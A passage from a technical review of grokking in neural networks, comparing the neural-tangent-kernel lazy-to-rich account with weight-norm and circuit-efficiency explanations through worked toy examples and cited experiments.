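| Kernel distance | The NTK at two checkpoints | Two kernel matrices |
| Kernel-label alignment | The current NTK and the labels | One kernel matrix per checkpoint |
| Leading eigenvectors | The NTK's strongest patterns and the features that solve the task | One kernel matrix and its top eigenvectors per checkpoint, plus prior knowledge of the useful features |
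| Relative weight change | The distance the weights have moved and their initial norm | Almost nothing |
| Linearized network | The real network and its first-order expansion, trained on the same data | Roughly a second training run |

During training, we compute alignment with the same formula as at initialization, but use the current kernel. We can interpret it using a derivation in *Two Speeds of Learning*. Suppose we freeze the kernel K at some checkpoint and start a new fit to the labels y from zero with squared loss. The residual is then −y, and half its squared length initially falls at the rate yᵀKy. Alignment is this rate normalized by the sizes of the kernel and the labels, so it measures how quickly the loss would initially fall in a new fit with the current features.

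### Distance is not usefulness

The kernel distance between K₁ and K₂ is

1 − ⟨K₁, K₂⟩ / (‖K₁‖ ‖K₂‖)

where ⟨K₁, K₂⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. Let K₁ be the 2 × 2 identity matrix, and let K₂ have ones on the diagonal and 0.5 in the other two places. The sum of products is 2 and the norms are √2 and √2.5, so the distance is 0.11. The labels play no part in this calculation, but they determine whether the change helps:

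| Labels | Alignment with K₁ | Alignment with K₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| (1, −1) | 0.71 | 0.32 |

Under K₂ the two examples look similar, which makes them easier to fit if their labels match and harder if their labels differ.

Alignment with the target can also improve greatly when the kernel moves only a small distance. In the polynomial model of Kumar and colleagues with D = 100, ε = 0.5 and α = 1, the kernel of a network that has learned the target exactly is again only 0.11 away from the initial one, but its alignment with the target has risen from 0.009 to 0.13. The distance is small because the 100 linear functions dominate both kernels, although they are useless for this target.

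Kernel distance is also unaffected by changes in the kernel's size. In the toy network f = abx, only the size can change, so the distance from initialization is always zero, even when the kernel more than doubles and the linearization fails.

### Inputs, outputs and checkpoints

Kernel distance depends strongly on the number of inputs. Suppose every input has a kernel value of 1 with itself, and the value between any two different inputs rises from 0 to 0.1. With two inputs, the distance is 0.005. With 1,000 inputs, it is 0.70, because pairs of different inputs far outnumber the inputs themselves. Distances are therefore not comparable across studies that use different numbers of inputs, and no single threshold can identify lazy networks in all of them.

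Alignment measured on training inputs can rise because the network has learned to separate the particular examples it memorized. Kumar and colleagues avoid this problem by evaluating alignment on test inputs. Averaging the kernel over outputs can also hide changes. If the kernel value for two inputs rises by 0.5 for one output and falls by 0.5 for another, the average stays the same.

Low alignment doesn't always mean the features are poor. In a toy example from *Two Speeds of Learning*, two classes have means 0.2 apart in a direction where each has variance 0.01. Both have variance 10 in a second direction, which contains no information about the class. A linear classifier that uses only the first direction classifies about 84% of the points correctly. But the alignment is only about 0.001, because the second direction dominates the kernel.

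Comparing individual eigenvectors is unreliable when their eigenvalues are nearly equal, because small changes in the kernel can mix them freely. In modular addition, for example, a sine and a cosine of the same frequency can have the same eigenvalue. Comparing the space that such eigenvectors span is safer.

Relative weight change takes little compute to measure, but weight decay distorts it. In the lazy phase that Lyu and colleagues describe, the weights shrink while the kernel keeps its shape. When the weights have shrunk to a tenth of their initial size, the relative weight change is 0.9, but the kernel distance is still close to zero. *Two Speeds of Learning* also repeats an earlier experiment with two-layer ReLU networks at five levels of richness. Late in training, relative weight change and kernel-label alignment both misorder some of these levels.

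The choice of checkpoint can distort any comparison with a "final" state. Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, found that on modular arithmetic a network's embedding keeps compressing for tens of thousands of steps after the network generalizes. At the grokking transition, the embedding's effective rank was 3–5 times its eventual value in an MLP and 1.3–1.5 times in a transformer. A network can also resemble its final state because it has stopped learning. In a control condition of *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (2026), the network's representations (its activations on the inputs) froze once it had memorized its data, so they stayed very similar to the final ones for the rest of training, although no useful structure ever formed.

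### Early movement in image classifiers

An early challenge to the lazy-to-rich account relied on kernel distance. In *Delays in generalization match delayed changes in representational geometry*, Zheng, Daruwalla and colleagues (2024) studied delayed generalization in image classification and found that the NTK moved significantly away from its initial state before test performance began to improve.

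Zheng and colleagues instead saw a rapid rise in manifold capacity at the time of grokking. Manifold capacity measures how easily a linear readout can separate the clouds of points formed by the representations of different classes. They saw no such sharp rise in runs that generalized without delay. They conclude that lazy and rich training can become decoupled from sudden generalization, and that geometry may explain grokking better.

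This result contradicts the idea that the kernel stays fixed until test performance improves. However, if feature learning causes generalization, the kernel has to move somewhat before that improvement. The NTK could stay still while the network fits its training data, then move before test predictions improve. Early movement is a problem for the lazy-to-rich account mainly if it happens while the network is still fitting the training data, because the early solution then differs from the one the initial kernel would give.

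### When do the useful features appear?

Eigenvectors give more information than distance when the useful features are known. *Feature Learning Dynamics under Grokking in a Sparse Parity Task* (Sanguino Baustiste, Bachmann and colleagues, 2024) tracks the NTK of a network learning sparse parity. While the network was overfitting, the kernel's eigenfunctions gave spurious features that did not generalize. Later, the leading eigenfunctions aligned well with the input features that predict the label. The lazy-to-rich account predicts this order for useful features, but the same order could occur even if the kernel was changing early in training. The spurious features could come from the initial weights, or the network could have learned them while it memorized.

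Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, tested whether the kernel's eigenvectors reveal the features a trained network uses. Lin found sharp drops in the NTK's spectrum for a one-layer MLP trained on modular addition. The eigenvectors above these drops recovered families of Fourier features, the sines and cosines that such networks use to solve the task. The method also recovered the known features of a toy model that stores more features than it has dimensions. Computing the kernel separately for each layer helped locate features.

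These results make the leading eigenvectors a credible measure of feature learning, at least on tasks whose solution is known. The kernel at the end of training shows which features the network has learned, but not when. The best evidence on timing in modular addition comes from two studies described earlier. In *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, Fourier patterns in the NTK sharpened after training accuracy had largely saturated. Mohamadi and colleagues found that the kernel changed far more after the network fit the training data than before. Both studies support the originally proposed timing in two-layer networks.

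### Two speeds of learning

*Two Speeds of Learning* tests the timing of kernel change on more tasks and architectures, and finds that it starts earlier. It divides each network into a readout (the final linear layer) and an encoder (everything before it). The tasks were addition modulo 113, the composition of permutations of five objects, and the product of three coordinates out of 40. An MLP and a transformer learned each task with three random seeds.

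The main measure is the critical dimension. Suppose we project the representations onto a random subspace and check whether a flat boundary still separates two classes. The critical dimension is roughly the smallest subspace dimension at which the classes remain separable at least half the time. It falls as the classes become easier to separate. Computing it took about one CPU minute per checkpoint, or three CPU hours for a run with 200 checkpoints.

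If features stayed fixed until grokking began, the critical dimension would stay flat and then drop. Instead it fell gradually throughout training. The share of the total fall that came before the onset of grokking varied with the task and architecture:

- On training inputs, it was roughly 20–80%.
- On test inputs, it was roughly 5–50%.

Here onset means the point at which test accuracy first passes 5% of its eventual maximum, or 60% accuracy on the parity task.

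The figures for test inputs are more relevant to generalization, because memorization alone can make the training classes easier to separate. Their range is too wide for a single verdict. If only 5% of the improvement comes before onset, the lazy-to-rich account is nearly right about the timing, but if the share is 50% it is clearly wrong. The share also depends on when training stops. If representations keep improving long after the network generalizes, a longer run lowers the share that came before onset. (The evidence is thinner for the parity transformer, which clearly grokked with only one of its three seeds.)

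Part of the apparent disagreement between the gradual fall in critical dimension and the sharp rise in manifold capacity that Zheng and colleagues saw could come from plotting a quantity instead of its reciprocal. For two classes, capacity is 2 divided by the critical dimension. If the critical dimension falls in equal steps from 20 to 15, 10 and 5, capacity rises from 0.10 to 0.13, 0.20 and 0.40, with two thirds of the rise in the last step. The two results also come from different tasks.

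*Two Speeds of Learning* also tracked kernel-label alignment, using only the readout's part of the NTK, which can be computed from inner products of the representations without gradients. Before grokking, alignment was higher on training inputs than on test inputs. The gap peaked around the time training accuracy saturated, then closed as test accuracy rose. The gap was much smaller in runs that did not grok. The study concludes that the readout adapts to the training examples faster than the encoder develops features that generalize.

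The gap would also appear if the encoder learned to separate the training classes first and the readout used the encoder's output, so the gap alone does not show that the readout causes the delay. Leaving out the earlier layers' parts of the kernel is another limitation, because a modular addition network also learns its circular representation of the numbers in those layers.

Kumar and colleagues saw alignment rise steadily in the polynomial model, but *Two Speeds of Learning* found a steady rise in only some runs. A steady rise in alignment is therefore not a universal marker of grokking.

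These experiments provide less evidence about the setting where the lazy theory is clearest, because five of the six combinations of task and architecture used AdamW and none used squared loss. The paper is also inconsistent about which networks should be lazy. According to one appendix, a larger final-layer scale makes training richer. Another describes a larger output scale as making training lazier, which agrees with the theory.

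One set of runs bears on the earlier dispute over output scale under AdamW. In these runs, the learning rate was divided by the scale, as AdamW roughly requires, instead of by its square. A larger scale still produced stronger grokking in a transformer trained on modular addition, so the effect Kumar and colleagues reported doesn't depend entirely on their learning-rate rule. But the lower learning rate also weakened weight decay at every step, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of laziness either.

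### Features that first get worse

*Two Speeds of Learning* also repeated the MNIST experiment of Liu and colleagues, using 1,000 training images and initial weights six times their usual size. Before grokking, the critical dimension increased. Over the same period, linear probes, which are new readouts trained on frozen representations, became less accurate, so the features were changing but getting worse.

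With ordinary initial weights and 10,000 images, the network no longer grokked and its features no longer deteriorated. The study therefore calls the original example spurious, which is debatable because test accuracy did rise late. It also notes that the network reached only about 80% test accuracy, whereas a support vector machine, a standard kernel classifier, can reach nearly 98%. That comparison seems unfair, because such a classifier normally needs far more than 1,000 MNIST images to reach that accuracy.

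The deterioration still shows that features can change early in an image classifier that generalizes late, without helping it generalize. Something similar may have happened in Zheng and colleagues' networks, where the kernels changed before test performance improved.

### A transformer that leaves its linearization early

Comparing a network with its linearization avoids choosing the inputs and outputs needed for a kernel matrix. Both versions start from the same weights and train on the same data, and the comparison shows when their losses separate. Kumar and colleagues used this test under AdamW. When the task was to imitate a random teacher network, the linearized version followed the real one until the loss had halved. The modular addition transformer diverged quickly from its linearization but still grokked.

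Kumar and colleagues suggest a second possible cause besides weight decay. In the runs of Nanda and colleagues, the weight norm rose sharply early in training, perhaps because of how adaptive optimizers behave at the start. Rough arithmetic makes this plausible. At a learning rate of 0.001, AdamW can move a weight by about 0.001 per step, so a weight that starts near 0.09, typical for a network of width 128, can move by its own size in about 90 steps.

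An early departure doesn't prove that the network has learned new features, because the linearized version can also fail when only the size of the kernel changes. In a homogeneous network with L = 2, halving all the weights reduces the kernel to a quarter of its size. Under gradient flow, the real network then reduces its remaining errors at a quarter of its former speed, while the linearized network does not slow down. The kernel's shape, including the relative strengths of its features, stays the same. A transformer is not exactly homogeneous, but weight decay could have a similar effect. Measuring kernel distance in the same run would help distinguish a change in size from a change in shape.

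Even so, the result fits poorly with the original account, which uses the linearized dynamics to explain the early solution. For this transformer, the standard example of grokking, the linearization describes only a short part of training.

### Does useful alignment mark the onset?

One can defend the account by arguing that the kernel's early movement is irrelevant to the task. On this view, the network generalizes when its kernel becomes aligned with the rule, whether or not its training was ever lazy. The sparse parity results fit this defence well, as does the MNIST network whose features initially got worse.

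Other results show that useful change can also come early. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, up to half of the improvement on test inputs came before onset. *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* gives a clearer example, in a group of networks trained with an added pressure towards the task's true structure. Thousands of epochs before test accuracy jumped, these networks' representations of held-out examples began to group by class, becoming more similar within classes than between them. With equally strong pressure towards a shuffled structure, hardly any such grouping appeared until late. The early grouping was therefore specific to the task, though it may not appear as early in ordinary training, which lacks this added pressure.

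Gradual useful change can still produce a sudden jump in accuracy, as in the model of kernel growth described earlier. But this defence needs a threshold, fixed in advance, for how much alignment is enough. Otherwise, one can always define the onset as whatever alignment the network had when it generalized.

Measuring the kernel's alignment with the test labels can also be circular. This alignment is already close to a measure of test performance, so finding that it rises with test accuracy explains little. A stricter test would freeze the NTK at each checkpoint, use it to fit kernel regression to the training labels alone, and record the test error. If this error fell before the network's own test error, the network would have learned useful features before it used them well. A linear probe is a limited version of this test, since it uses only the final-layer representations.

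### What the revised claim gives up

The original claim is still supported for the polynomial model, because the real network and its linearization have the same early dynamics. Kumar and colleagues proposed that the memorizing solutions in earlier grokking experiments also come from lazy training. This is a strong claim because, under lazy training with squared loss, the initial kernel and the training data completely determine the early solution. If the kernel changes shape during the fit, calculating that solution from the initial weights requires following the training.

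Mohamadi and colleagues' proof that kernels fail on modular addition would no longer explain the early failure either, because it covers only fixed kernels. A kernel that has adapted to the training sums could in principle do better, so its failure on the remaining sums needs a separate explanation.

The revision also changes the proposed role of the output scale α. The network may never be lazy, and if so, a large α can only slow the growth of useful features relative to the fit to the training data. The sweeps over α are compatible with both the original account and the revision.

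The remaining claim, that useful features develop more slowly than the network fits its training data, agrees better with the measurements but is less distinctive. A theory in which weight decay gradually favours a different solution could predict the same order of events without involving a kernel.

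## Are the lazy-to-rich and weight-norm explanations the same?

Two explanations based on weight norm are older than the lazy-to-rich account. Liu and colleagues proposed that networks generalize only when their weight norm lies in a certain band, which training can take a long time to reach. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) proposed that the generalizing solution reaches the same loss with smaller weights, so weight decay eventually favours it. Neither explanation involves a kernel, but both share many predictions with the lazy-to-rich account.

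### A band of weight norms

Liu and colleagues trained networks at many fixed weight norms, rescaling the weights to their original norm after each optimizer step. Plotted against the norm, the training loss is L-shaped. It is high when the weights are too small to fit the data and close to zero above that point. The test loss is U-shaped, with its lowest values in a band they call the Goldilocks zone. Above this band, the network can fit the training data in many ways, most of which generalize badly.

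On this view, a network whose weights start out too large quickly fits its training data at roughly its initial norm. The gradient of the loss then almost vanishes, and weight decay slowly shrinks the weights until they reach the band. Since decay shrinks the norm like e^(−λt), this takes a time of

(1/λ) ln(initial norm / norm of the band)

In the modular addition transformer, the time to generalize was inversely proportional to the weight decay λ over about two orders of magnitude. On MNIST this held for λ between 0.1 and 1, but with weaker decay the network generalized sooner than inverse proportionality predicts.

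Liu and colleagues also used the account to look for grokking in new settings. A film-review classifier trained on 1,000 reviews, with initial weights six times the usual size, fitted its training data within 100 steps and began to generalize around step 1,000. A network that predicted a property of molecules, with initial weights three times the usual size, showed a sharp drop in test loss around step 10,000. The molecule result is hard to explain with the account because that run had no weight decay. Liu and colleagues infer that there was some implicit regularization, but they don't identify it.

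The norm account needs an extra idea for modular addition, because the transformer groks with ordinary initial weights. Its weight norm rose while it memorized, then fell below its initial value as it generalized. Liu and colleagues argue that the position of the band depends on how the network represents the numbers. The later layers have to handle on the order of p² unrelated examples if the representation is random, but only about p if it is orderly. An initial norm that suits the random representation is therefore too large for the orderly one. So the norm account relies on feature learning to explain modular addition, the standard example of grokking.

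They then reduced the transformer's initial weights to 0.8 times the usual size and held the norm constant. Training and test accuracy rose almost together.

### The cheaper solution

Varma and colleagues describe a network as a mixture of circuits, internal mechanisms that turn inputs into scores. One circuit is more efficient than another if it produces equally large scores with a smaller weight norm. They argue that three ingredients are enough for grokking:

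- The network can fit its data with a memorizing circuit or a generalizing one.
- The generalizing circuit is more efficient.
- The network learns the generalizing circuit more slowly.

Minimizing cross-entropy keeps increasing the scores, while weight decay shrinks the weights. Once both circuits exist, the network can lower its total loss by strengthening the efficient circuit and weakening the other.

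Which circuit is more efficient should depend on the number of training examples. A memorizing circuit has to store every new example, while a generalizing circuit already handles it. Varma and colleagues therefore expect a critical training-set size, below which memorizing is more efficient. They tested this with one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113. They trained some networks on random labels, so that these could only memorize. As the training set grew, the memorizing networks needed a larger norm to produce the same scores, while networks that had generalized needed the same norm at every size.

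The theory also predicted two new phenomena. In "ungrokking", a network that already generalizes goes back to memorizing when it continues training on a small part of its data. In experiments, test accuracy fell from near-perfect to near zero below a fairly sharp threshold in dataset size that hardly depended on λ. In "semi-grokking", a network trained on a dataset close to the critical size ends with intermediate test accuracy, such as 83% in one run. Semi-grokking was rare, with at least 6 clear cases in 200 runs.

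These results are good evidence that weight decay selects the more efficient circuit. They are weaker evidence about the cause of the delay, because the explanation assumes that the generalizing circuit is learned slowly. Varma and colleagues illustrate this assumption with a simulation in which each circuit's strength is the product of two factors. The first factor starts at zero for both circuits, and the second starts much smaller for the generalizing circuit. If the second factor starts at 1 for the memorizing circuit and 0.1 for the generalizing circuit, the memorizing circuit's strength initially grows 100 times as fast.

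In lazy-to-rich terms, the simulated network's kernel starts out weak in the generalizing direction and strengthens there during training. The simulation therefore builds in the kind of mismatch that Kumar and colleagues use to explain why networks memorize first. Varma and colleagues don't explain why real generalizing circuits develop slowly, but for tasks like modular addition they expect the reason to be something other than large initial weights.

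### Can the norm alone decide?

Lyu and colleagues object that rescaling all the weights of a homogeneous classifier leaves its decisions unchanged, so the norm alone cannot determine how well the classifier generalizes. The objection extends to training. If we multiply the initial weights of a network with L = 2 by 10 and its output by 0.01, raise the learning rate 100-fold and divide the weight decay by 100, gradient descent produces exactly the same outputs as before at every step, although the norm is always ten times as large. No particular norm can therefore be special unless the output scale is also fixed.

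This doesn't invalidate the experiments of Liu and colleagues, because at each norm their networks learned different weight directions, not rescaled copies of one another. But it does suggest another reading of them. Because weight scale and output scale are interchangeable in a homogeneous network, a sweep over fixed norms is also a sweep over output scales, and the networks with the largest norms train lazily. The right-hand side of the U may simply show that lazy networks generalize badly on these tasks. (The networks in question were not exactly homogeneous, so the equivalence is approximate.)

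The objection doesn't apply to the efficiency claim, because that claim compares scores at the same norm. Suppose two circuits in a network with L = 2 both have a smallest score of 10, one with norm 5 and the other with norm 4. Scaled to norm 1, their smallest scores are 10/25 = 0.4 and 10/16 = 0.625. These scaled scores are the circuits' margins, so the more efficient circuit has the larger margin. The most efficient solution in this sense is the maximum-margin solution, which is also the late solution in the classification theorems of Lyu and colleagues, so here the two accounts agree about where training ends up.

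### Grokking while the norm rises

Kumar and colleagues object to both norm accounts with two networks that grok without weight decay while their weight norm rises.

In the polynomial task, the weight norm has to rise whenever αε is below 1, because the exact solution then has longer weight vectors than the initial network. For α = 1 and ε = 0.5, the squared norm doubles. If one also subtracts the initial output, as Kumar and colleagues recommend when varying α, the second-moment matrix M has to grow by ββᵀ/(αε). Every exact solution then has a larger norm than the initial weights, for any α.

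The other counterexample, addition modulo 23 with 100 hidden neurons and 90% of the pairs used for training, is less convincing. The test set contains only 53 sums, so each one changes test accuracy by almost two percentage points. The delay is also short. In a plotted run on addition modulo a small prime, training accuracy became perfect at about 2,000 epochs and test accuracy followed at about 3,000–4,000.

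The large training share creates a further problem, because a network could fill in many missing sums by elimination. The addition table is a Latin square, so the right answer for any held-out pair is missing from the training entries in its row and column. Each of the 22 wrong answers has only about a 1% chance of being missing from both. For roughly 80% of held-out pairs, this leaves only one answer, which a learner could find without knowing anything about addition. With 40% of the table used for training at p = 97, elimination would almost never work.

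The same argument may explain why test accuracy starts close to zero instead of at the 4% expected from guessing. In a wide network with random weights, the initial kernel depends only on how many numbers two pairs share. The training pairs most similar to a held-out pair are in its row and column, and none of them has the right answer. A lazy fit therefore tends to rank the right answer last. The near-zero accuracy is consistent with the early lazy fit that Kumar and colleagues propose, even if the later generalization is harder to interpret.

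The loss curves show that the training loss was still about 0.06 when training accuracy reached 100%, and that it later fell to zero. The remaining residuals could change the features without weight decay. The weight-norm explanations mainly address a different situation, in which the training loss has almost stopped falling but the test loss is still falling.

A rising norm also doesn't directly refute the efficiency claim, which compares two solutions with the same training loss. If the norm rises while the training loss is still falling, the better fit may explain the rise, and memorizing the data equally well might have required even larger weights. Testing the claim would require a memorizing solution with the same loss and a smaller norm than the generalizing one. Kumar and colleagues say the generalizing solution has the higher norm in both tasks, but they compare it with the solution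 the network started from.

The counterexamples do show that grokking can occur without weight decay and without a falling norm. Varma and colleagues had already conceded that their explanation is incomplete for this reason. They suggest that gradient descent has its own implicit bias towards efficient circuits, which adds to the effect of weight decay. This bias could explain why grokking becomes slower with weaker decay but doesn't disappear. It would also make their explanation harder to refute, unless one specifies the bias independently.

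### Where the accounts agree

For a network with large initial weights, the two explanations describe much the same process. Lyu and colleagues prove that weight decay ends lazy training at time (1/λ) log σ. This is the same formula that Liu and colleagues gave a year earlier if the band of weight norms lies at σ = 1, in which case the band marks the norm at which lazy training ends.

This reading also explains an apparent conflict on MNIST, where Kumar and colleagues removed the delay by lowering the output scale α to 0.0001 without changing the initial norm. If the band were fixed, this change should have had no effect. But a network with a smaller output scale needs larger weights to produce the same outputs. In a homogeneous network, the band scales as α^(−1/L), so it shifts upward by a factor of about 22 for three layers. An initial norm that was several times too large before the shift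 would no longer be too large. The norm account can therefore explain the result, but only if the band depends on α, which also controls laziness.

Kumar and colleagues also tested weight decay λ and output scale α together in the modular addition transformer. Raising λ from 1 to 5 removed the delay, and raising α from 0.5 to 1.4 restored it. They interpret this as weight decay pushing the network out of the lazy regime while a larger output scale keeps it in. They cite an earlier proof that the NTK changes at a rate proportional to λ, which would explain why the delay scales like 1/λ.

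However, AdamW makes this test ambiguous in the same way as the output-scale sweep on the transformer. If the runs used the rule η = η₀/α², the settings were:

| α | λ | Learning rate η | Shrinkage per step ηλ | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 4η₀ | 4η₀ | Long |
| 0.5 | 5 | 4η₀ | 20η₀ | None |
| 1.4 | 5 | 0.51η₀ | 2.6η₀ | Long |

The last run would then have had weaker decay per step than the first and a learning rate almost eight times smaller. Either difference could have brought the delay back without any change in laziness. The order of the results is equally consistent with the lazy-to-rich account and with a norm account in which only ηλ matters.

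### Moving along the set of fitted solutions

Boursier and colleagues prove a version of the norm explanation that does not depend on laziness. They show that a network with very weak weight decay first fits its training data and then drifts towards smaller weights. When a network has more weights than it needs, the solutions that fit the data usually form a continuous set, and they prove that the weights drift along this set in the direction that reduces their norm fastest.

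Besides a smooth loss and bounded weights, the theorem requires two things of this set:

- It is a smooth surface of minima, without corners or crossings.
- Moving off this surface always raises the loss with at least some minimum curvature.

For squared loss at a perfect fit, the curvatures in the last condition are the non-zero eigenvalues of the NTK matrix, so the condition requires that the kernel not become too weak anywhere along the surface.

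The toy network f = abx, trained on x = 1 with target 1, meets all these conditions. Its solutions lie on the curve ab = 1, where the curvature a² + b² is never below 2. If training starts at a = 10 and b = 0, the fast phase is the lazy fit, which ends near a = 10 and b = 0.1. In the slow phase, weight decay moves the weights along the curve towards a = b = 1.

During the slow phase, the squared norm falls from 100 to 2, but the product ab stays at 1, so the network's predictions don't change for any input. A falling norm therefore doesn't guarantee better generalization. Boursier and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem concerns only optimization, not test loss. For grokking to occur, moving along the surface has to improve the predictions on new inputs.

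The weight-norm explanation is broader than the lazy-to-rich one because it doesn't require the first solution to be a kernel solution, but narrower because it requires weight decay.

### Holding the norm constant

If networks generalize because their weight norm falls, preventing the fall should prevent generalization. Lyle and colleagues tested this with a transformer that learned addition modulo 117 from 20% of the pairs. They trained it with a range of learning rates and weight decays, either letting the norm vary or periodically rescaling the weights to keep it roughly constant. Training lasted a million steps, and almost all the networks fit their training data within about the first 1,000.

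With a constant norm, the transformer generalized quickly and consistently across random seeds. When the norm could vary, the transformer needed strong weight decay to do the same. Generalization therefore does not require a falling norm, even in the kind of transformer both norm papers studied.

Lyle and colleagues attribute the result to the effective learning rate, the size of an update relative to the size of the weights. For Adam this is roughly η divided by the weight norm. If the norm triples while the network memorizes, each later step changes the direction of the weights only a third as much. Holding the norm constant prevents this slowdown, and weight decay reverses it. On this view, the norm matters because it affects how fast features can change.

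A second experiment also suggests that large updates matter. The network first trained for several hundred thousand steps at a learning rate too low for grokking. Raising the rate to 0.01 then changed its features and made it generalize, but raising it to 0.001 did not.

But changing features was not always enough for generalization. When Lyle and colleagues added layer normalization to the transformer, the networks with constant norm failed to generalize. The normalization made the inputs to attention much larger, and with a fixed norm the network couldn't shrink the attention weights to compensate. Applying weight decay only to the scale parameters of the normalization layers solved the problem. The size of particular weights can therefore matter for reasons that neither the total norm nor the speed of feature learning captures.

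### Penalties other than weight decay

Weight decay penalizes the Euclidean norm, but other penalties can also produce grokking. Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025), in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, replace it with λ times a general penalty h(w). They prove that for small λ, training first fits the data near the initial weights and then reduces the penalty. The second phase takes about

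d²/(ηλδ)

steps, where d is the distance from the first fit to the nearest solution of the penalized problem and δ is the required precision.

The theorem assumes that the gradient is large enough near the starting point for the network to fit its data without moving far. For squared loss, this holds if twice the initial loss is below R²μ, where μ is the smallest NTK eigenvalue within a distance R of the initial weights. This resembles a condition for lazy training, although the kernel may change within that distance.

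The theorem states that training reaches the required precision if and only if it runs this long. The "only if" seems too strong, because the proof sketch relies on upper bounds, which show only how long is enough. With ordinary weight decay, for instance, weights that don't affect the loss shrink exponentially, so the required time grows like log(1/δ) instead of 1/δ. The dependence on 1/(ηλ) is the same in both cases.

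In one experiment, Notsawo and colleagues trained a network to recover a list of 100 numbers, only five of them non-zero, from 30 linear measurements. They used a learning rate of η = 0.1 and an L1 penalty of strength λ = 0.00001, so 1/(ηλ) is a million steps. The training error fell quickly and the recovery error much later. When they replaced the L1 penalty with weight decay and started from large weights, the test error dropped abruptly as the norm shrank, but the network never recovered the right numbers. With fewer measurements than unknowns, weight decay leads to a linear combination of the 30 measurement vectors, and a sparse list is almost never such a combination.

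This model is linear, so its features and kernel never change. With the L1 penalty, it still reaches the same kind of sparse solution as Lyu and colleagues' diagonal network does with ordinary weight decay. A generalized norm account applies to both models, while the lazy-to-rich account applies only to the diagonal network, whose kernel changes.

Notsawo and colleagues also provide a better rising-norm example than addition modulo 23, with a large test set and little room for elimination. They trained a network with one hidden layer on 40% of the table for p = 97, using an L1 penalty, weight decay, or a penalty on the nuclear norms of the weight matrices. The network grokked with all three, and weaker penalties lengthened the delay. With the L1 penalty, the network generalized even though its Euclidean norm rose. This result counts against the Euclidean norm as an explanation, but not against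 regularization in general.

### Which experiments separate them?

Larger initial weights and weaker decay lengthen the delay under both kinds of account, so the many experiments that vary only these settings can't decide between them. The predictions differ in other cases:

| Change | Norm accounts | Lazy-to-rich account | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger output scale, same initial norm, no weight decay | No effect if the band is fixed | Longer delay | Longer delay in the polynomial task |
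| Norm held constant from the usual initial value | No late improvement through a falling norm | Generalization if features change | Fast generalization in a transformer without layer normalization |
| Norm falls, features fixed | Improvement if smaller weights generalize better | No new features, so the initial ones must suffice | Some improvement in sparse recovery, but the wrong solution |
| Fewer training examples after grokking | Return to memorizing below a critical size | No clear prediction | Ungrokking |

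The middle two rows favour feature learning over the Euclidean norm as the cause of generalization. A transformer generalized when its features changed at constant norm, while a linear model with fixed features failed to generalize even though its norm fell. But these were different models on different tasks, and the linear model did generalize with an L1 penalty. Ungrokking favours the efficiency claim, because a network that has learned good features should keep them unless something makes memorizing more efficient.

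A direct test would make each change separately in the same network, on the same task and from the same large initial weights. In the first run, the experimenter would hold the norm constant and gradually lower the output scale, which ends lazy training. In the second, the experimenter would train the linearized network with weight decay, so that the norm falls but the features cannot change. The lazy-to-rich explanation predicts late generalization only in the first run, while a pure weight-norm explanation predicts it only in the second. In an exactly homogeneous network, the first run is certain to match ordinary weight decay, given a suitable learning-rate schedule, because lowering the norm is then mathematically equivalent to lowering the output scale. The test would be more informative in a transformer, where the two are not equivalent.

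## Which cases of grokking does the lazy-to-rich account not explain?

The lazy-to-rich account does not explain why several kinds of linear model fit their training data long before they generalize. The account requires features to change during training, but a linear model f(x) = w · φ(x) has fixed features φ(x). These features are also its gradient with respect to the weights, so its NTK stays constant and the model remains lazy throughout training.

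Kumar and colleagues attribute late generalization to the network first finding a kernel solution that generalizes badly and eventually leaving it. A linear model cannot learn new features, so any delay in its generalization must come from how slowly it reaches its final solution.

### A slow direction and a threshold

Suppose the model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ must learn the target x₁ + x₂, starting from w₁ = w₂ = 0. The training inputs are (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), and the test inputs are the four points whose coordinates are 1 or −1. Under gradient flow on half the mean squared residual, w₁ is e^(−t) below 1 at time t, and w₂ is e^(−0.01t) below 1. The second weight learns 100 times more slowly because the second coordinate is so small in the training data.

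If a prediction counts as correct when it is within 0.1 of the target, training goes as follows:

| t | Training loss (mean squared residual) | Test loss | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.0089 | 0.89 | 100% | 0% |
| 100 | 0.0014 | 0.14 | 100% | 0% |
| 220 | 0.00012 | 0.012 | 100% | 0% |
| 240 | 0.00008 | 0.008 | 100% | 100% |

All four test predictions become correct at about t = 230, when e^(−0.01t) falls to 0.1. The training dynamics don't change at that moment, and the test loss falls smoothly. The threshold causes the jump in accuracy but not the delay. The test loss only reaches 0.0089 at t = 236, long after the training loss reached that value.

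### Linear regression with barely enough examples

Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023), in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, solved a high-dimensional version of this problem. A linear "teacher" labels n D-dimensional Gaussian inputs, and a linear "student" learns the labels by gradient descent, without weight decay in the basic version.

New inputs vary equally in every direction, but a finite training set varies less in some directions than in others. For D < n and large samples, the smallest variance is

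v₀ = (1 − √(D/n))²

Along a direction with variance v, the student's error shrinks as e^(−2ηvt), where η is the learning rate and t is the number of training steps. The training loss weights the squared error in each direction by v, while the test loss weights all directions equally. Errors in low-variance directions therefore last longest and hardly affect the training loss. Late in training, most of the remaining error is in the direction with the smallest variance, v₀, so the test loss is about 1/v₀ times the training loss.

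Levi and colleagues count a prediction as correct if its squared error is below a fixed tolerance. For very strict tolerances, the delay between 95% training accuracy and 95% test accuracy is approximately

log(1/v₀)/(4ηv₀)

steps, which grows without limit as D approaches n. For a tolerance of 0.001 and η = 0.01, solving their late-time equations numerically gives a delay of roughly 20 steps at D/n = 0.1 and 20,000 at D/n = 0.9. (The limiting formula overestimates these delays by a factor of two to three.) If D is larger than n, the training inputs do not vary at all in some directions, and without weight decay the student never generalizes fully.

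Levi and colleagues conclude that the late jump is an artefact of how they define accuracy, not a change from memorization to understanding. Their equations support this, since at D/n = 0.9 the test loss has already fallen by about 98% when training accuracy reaches 95% and the apparent delay begins.

The same theory closely approximates the training curves of a two-layer tanh network with 200 hidden neurons, if one treats its NTK as fixed. A neural network can therefore show this kind of delay without leaving the lazy regime.

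### Logistic regression near the limit of separability

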